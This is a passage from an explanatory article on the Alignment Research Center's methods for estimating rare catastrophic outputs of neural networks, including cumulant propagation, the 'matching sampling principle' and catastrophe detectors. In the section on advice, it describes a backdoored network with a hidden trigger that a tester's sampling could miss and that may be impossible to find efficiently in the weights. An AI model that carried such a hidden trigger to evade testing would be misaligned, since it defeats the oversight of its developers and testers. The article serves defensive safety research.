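This estimate is exact. Sampling would need about 21,000 draws to reach a relative error of 1%, because the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.584, or 1.46 times the mean.

For an input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean output is $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. Wu gives the example of a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$. Its output is positive with probability about $8\times10^{-24}$, so no feasible sample would distinguish it from a neuron that always outputs zero, but the formula gives a mean above zero.

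Xu also considers describing the activations as a sum of independent features, like those interpretability researchers extract with sparse autoencoders. Choosing the features is difficult because the usual measure of fit measures how well they describe typical behaviour. A set that scores well could therefore omit a "lethality" feature that rarely matters but determines the risk of catastrophe.

### Where the errors enter

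The errors in these estimates come from the ReLUs. The output of a ReLU isn't Gaussian even if its input is, but the calculation for the next layer treats it as Gaussian. Multiplying activations by a weight matrix causes no error, because their means and covariances transform exactly.

A Gaussian approximation to activations can be adequate for estimating averages but useless for estimating rare outputs. Suppose the input $x$ is a standard Gaussian, the first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the second adds them to give $|x|$, which has mean 0.798 and standard deviation 0.603. Approximating $|x|$ by a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives a mean of 0.153 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$, 8% below the true value of 0.167. The same approximation gives a probability of $5.4\times10^{-8}$ that $|x|$ exceeds 4, while the true probability is $6.3\times10^{-5}$,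 over 1,000 times higher.

This kind of error is smaller in wide networks, because each neuron adds up many activations and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian.

But width doesn't help when two layers repeat the same computation. Xu gives an example from Thomas Read, in which $h(x)$ is a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and otherwise looks random. The first layer passes on $x$ and $h(x)$. The second computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer description can't express how $h(x)$ depends on $x$, so it treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. To avoid the error, a method has to look at more than one layer at a time and detect that both compute the same thing.

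Xu identifies another flaw, with an example from Eric Neyman. As with QLD and GA-AMLS, the fitted distribution normally includes activations that no input produces. If a network checks its own activations for consistency, the check passes on every real input, but the estimate gives it some chance of failing. Allowing only combinations of activations that some input produces does not fix this, because the estimate could then be above zero only if a catastrophic input existed. Suppose a function is equally likely to be zero everywhere or to output 1 on exactly one of its $N$ inputs, and nobody can tell which. A reasonable estimate of the chance that a random input gives 1 is $1/(2N)$, but under this restriction the estimator would have to return zero unless it could determine that such an input exists.

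Xu suggests replacing the full distribution with summary quantities, such as averages of products of activations, and carrying only those forward, even if no distribution has exactly those values.

### Networks with random weights

ARC first tried this kind of approach on a single layer. In the case Hilton described in his 2025 talk, the input is Gaussian, the layer multiplies it by a matrix, and the task is to estimate the probability that every output is positive. If the outputs were independent, the probability for $k$ outputs would be $2^{-k}$. But two outputs with a correlation of 0.1 are both positive 26.6% of the time instead of 25%, and such differences add up over many outputs.

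The method processes the outputs one at a time, updating a polynomial that approximates a function equal to 1 where all the outputs so far are positive and 0 elsewhere. It then computes the polynomial's average exactly. Hilton's team proved that the method's error falls at least as fast as naive sampling's, and in their tests it fell slightly faster. The tests counted one polynomial term as one sample, although a term takes more computation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to random logical formulas and random matrices.

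*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (ARC, May 2026) covers networks with several layers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron. The paper's MLPs have $n$ neurons in each layer and random weights. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs, given its weights.

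The method describes each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Those of third order and above measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. For a single neuron, for example, the third cumulant measures how lopsided its distribution is. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have a variance of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
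2. At each weight matrix, transform the cumulants exactly.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials suited to the neuron's mean and variance, and use the first terms to compute the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, return the mean.

The method's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the network's width $n$ grows, where $K$ is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. For $K\ge3$, the computation in the most efficient version grows roughly as $n^K$.

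This accuracy depends on treating the largest dependencies carefully. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so the later terms of the series hardly matter in a wide network. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so dropping the same terms there causes an error that width doesn't reduce. The method therefore handles these cases separately. Removing that step and a related correction stopped the error from shrinking with width and left the method unable to compete with sampling.

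To reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, naive sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The paper proves that the cumulant method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is $n$ times less. The proof applies to very wide networks of fixed depth when the required error is on the order of $1/n^2$ or less. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU.

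The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed naive sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers $L$ as $(L/n)^K$, so doubling the depth would increase it eightfold at $K=3$, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones. The method's advantage in running time was generally smaller, but with two hidden layers it was still faster than sampling.

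### Rare outputs in random networks

The test of low probabilities used 205 random networks of width 256, with the last ReLU replaced by a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. Tracking cumulants up to the third order took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs.

Naive sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. The cumulant method had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around $1.8\times10^{-6}$, where naive sampling would need about 6 million runs to match it. The cumulant method was more accurate than every baseline down to almost $10^{-8}$, although at the lowest probabilities no method did much better than guessing zero.

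One baseline estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail, much as GLD does. A version that also estimated the third cumulant from samples was more accurate, but calculating the third cumulant from the weights was more accurate than either with the same amount of computation.

The test shows that a deduced estimate can beat naive sampling and simple extrapolation for rare outputs. But the test didn't include importance sampling, which would probably be a strong baseline because the test's Gaussian inputs are easy to shift and reweight.

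### Deduced estimates as training objectives

Wu tried training small recurrent networks against a deduced estimate. These networks read a list of numbers one at a time and have to name the position of the second-largest. The goal was to maximise accuracy, but accuracy on a given list is either 0 or 1, and a slight change in the weights almost never alters it. The gradient of accuracy is therefore zero, so ordinary training optimises a substitute, cross-entropy loss.

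Wu's method divides the possible inputs into cases by which numbers are the largest and second-largest and which neurons are active. The network is linear within each case. The method describes the inputs in each case with a Gaussian, keeps the 10,000 most probable cases, and adds up the chances of a correct answer.

For lists of three numbers, Wu could calculate the accuracy exactly. Training on this calculation raised one network's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, from 83.8% to 85.4%, compared with 0.9 points for the better of two sampling-based alternatives. On 16 networks with longer lists, training on the approximate method usually improved on the cross-entropy baseline, but a sampling-based loss that smooths the jump between right and wrong answers usually produced the most accurate network.

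Wu calls this the first compelling example of deductive estimators beating traditional methods. That is true when the comparison is with cross-entropy, but sampling could usually do as well or better with the smoothed loss. The result is still relevant to trained networks, because Wu had trained all of these with cross-entropy before applying the new method. However, the networks had fewer than 100 parameters, and the number of cases can double with every neuron.

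The 2026 paper used its cumulant method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the cumulant method's guarantees apply only to random networks, and training makes a network less random. Another is that sampling errors tend to cancel over many training steps, while the bias in a deduced estimate can persist.

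### The matching sampling principle

The results on random networks are part of a larger conjecture, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that a mechanistic algorithm, if given advice that points out the relevant structure, should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well and in about the same time.

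Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is random and $c$ is a part of the input that specifies the question. The algorithm $\mathbb{G}$ receives $\theta$, $c$, an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an advice string $\pi$, whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of $\theta$. The principle requires

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

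The right-hand side is the squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The same advice has to work for many values of $c$, because otherwise it could contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm must not assume that unseen inputs behave like seen ones without identifying a reason. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled $n$-bit inputs, but its weights give no reason to expect anything other than 0. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no explanation for the 1s would count only those 100 inputs and return $100/2^n$.

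Backdoors show why the algorithm needs advice. Suppose a network has a secret 30-bit trigger, like the altered hash function. A tester with enough compute for 100 billion random runs would hit the trigger about 93 times, which is enough to estimate the probability well. A mechanistic algorithm with the same compute would have to find the backdoor in the weights, and Hilton points out that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a backdoor is there. If the advice string contained the trigger, the algorithm could calculate the probability directly.

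In practice, someone has to find the advice. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an "explaining" algorithm runs alongside training and builds up the advice as the network acquires its structure. The algorithm is allowed at most a fixed multiple of the training time, because if training had enough compute to create the structure, a parallel process should have enough to record it. This might work for a developer, but a tester who receives a finished model without its training history could not build the advice this way.

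### What it would take to match importance sampling

For rare outputs, matching naive sampling is a low standard. If an output has probability $p$, the variance of the yes-or-no result is about $p$, so the principle allows a squared error of $p/N$ for $N$ runs. An algorithm that always returns zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/N$. With 65,536 runs and a probability of $10^{-7}$, the principle would allow a typical error of 12 times the probability.

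ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured networks, including trained ones. This is a further conjecture that the inequality doesn't guarantee.

Hilton says that the strongest form of the principle would require doing better than any sampling method, including importance sampling. This would be a meaningful standard for rare outputs, because a good importance sampler has a small error even when the probability is tiny. One argument for this form treats the importance sampler as a program that takes random numbers as input. If the sampler's estimates are unbiased, their average is the probability, so one can apply the principle to the sampler instead of the original network. Because the argument requires unbiased estimates, it covers ITGIS but not MHIS. It also requires advice about how the sampler interacts with the network.

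The 2024 result doesn't refute either form, because QLD received no advice and used nothing from the layers before the last. But it is hard to see what result could refute them, because ARC holds that if a mechanistic algorithm with advice does worse than sampling, the advice must have been incomplete. It is easier to test the principle on one kind of network at a time, by checking whether someone can supply an algorithm and advice that work for it. ARC has done this for wide random networks but, as Hilton acknowledges, not for realistic transformers.

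### Trained networks

A network with random weights has no learned structure, so the algorithm doesn't have to find any. Success on random networks shows that an approximation can be carried through several layers without its errors growing too large, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can find the structure in a trained network. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 essay warns that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe, because training doesn't produce random weights.

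The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has started with a small trained case, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. The cumulant method isn't expected to work here because it drops the high-order cumulants, which could be the largest for some choices of the trained weights. Instead, the advice string would contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The researchers believe they can learn these coefficients during training, but they would then have to sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC reported that it could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and that it had made partial progress otherwise. The May 2026 paper still listed trained networks as an open problem and said they would probably require access to the training history.

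*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a researcher's notes on ARC's problems, describes it as unclear why solving them would be so valuable. *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a comment on Xu's essay, argues that if the catastrophe detector is a single run of a weaker model, a developer could run it on every output during deployment, which would solve most of the problem without estimating any probabilities. The comment adds that a more thorough detector will probably be a system of models that reason at length and use other software, and that a method for one neural network may not extend to such a system.

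The objection points to a real gap, since Xu's own proposed detector would question the stronger model and run experiments. Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to handle long outputs and even programs that the model writes and runs, and he concedes that this sounds "scarily ambitious". This is one reason ARC also works on examples from number theory and cryptography, where it aims to find a method for any formal computation.
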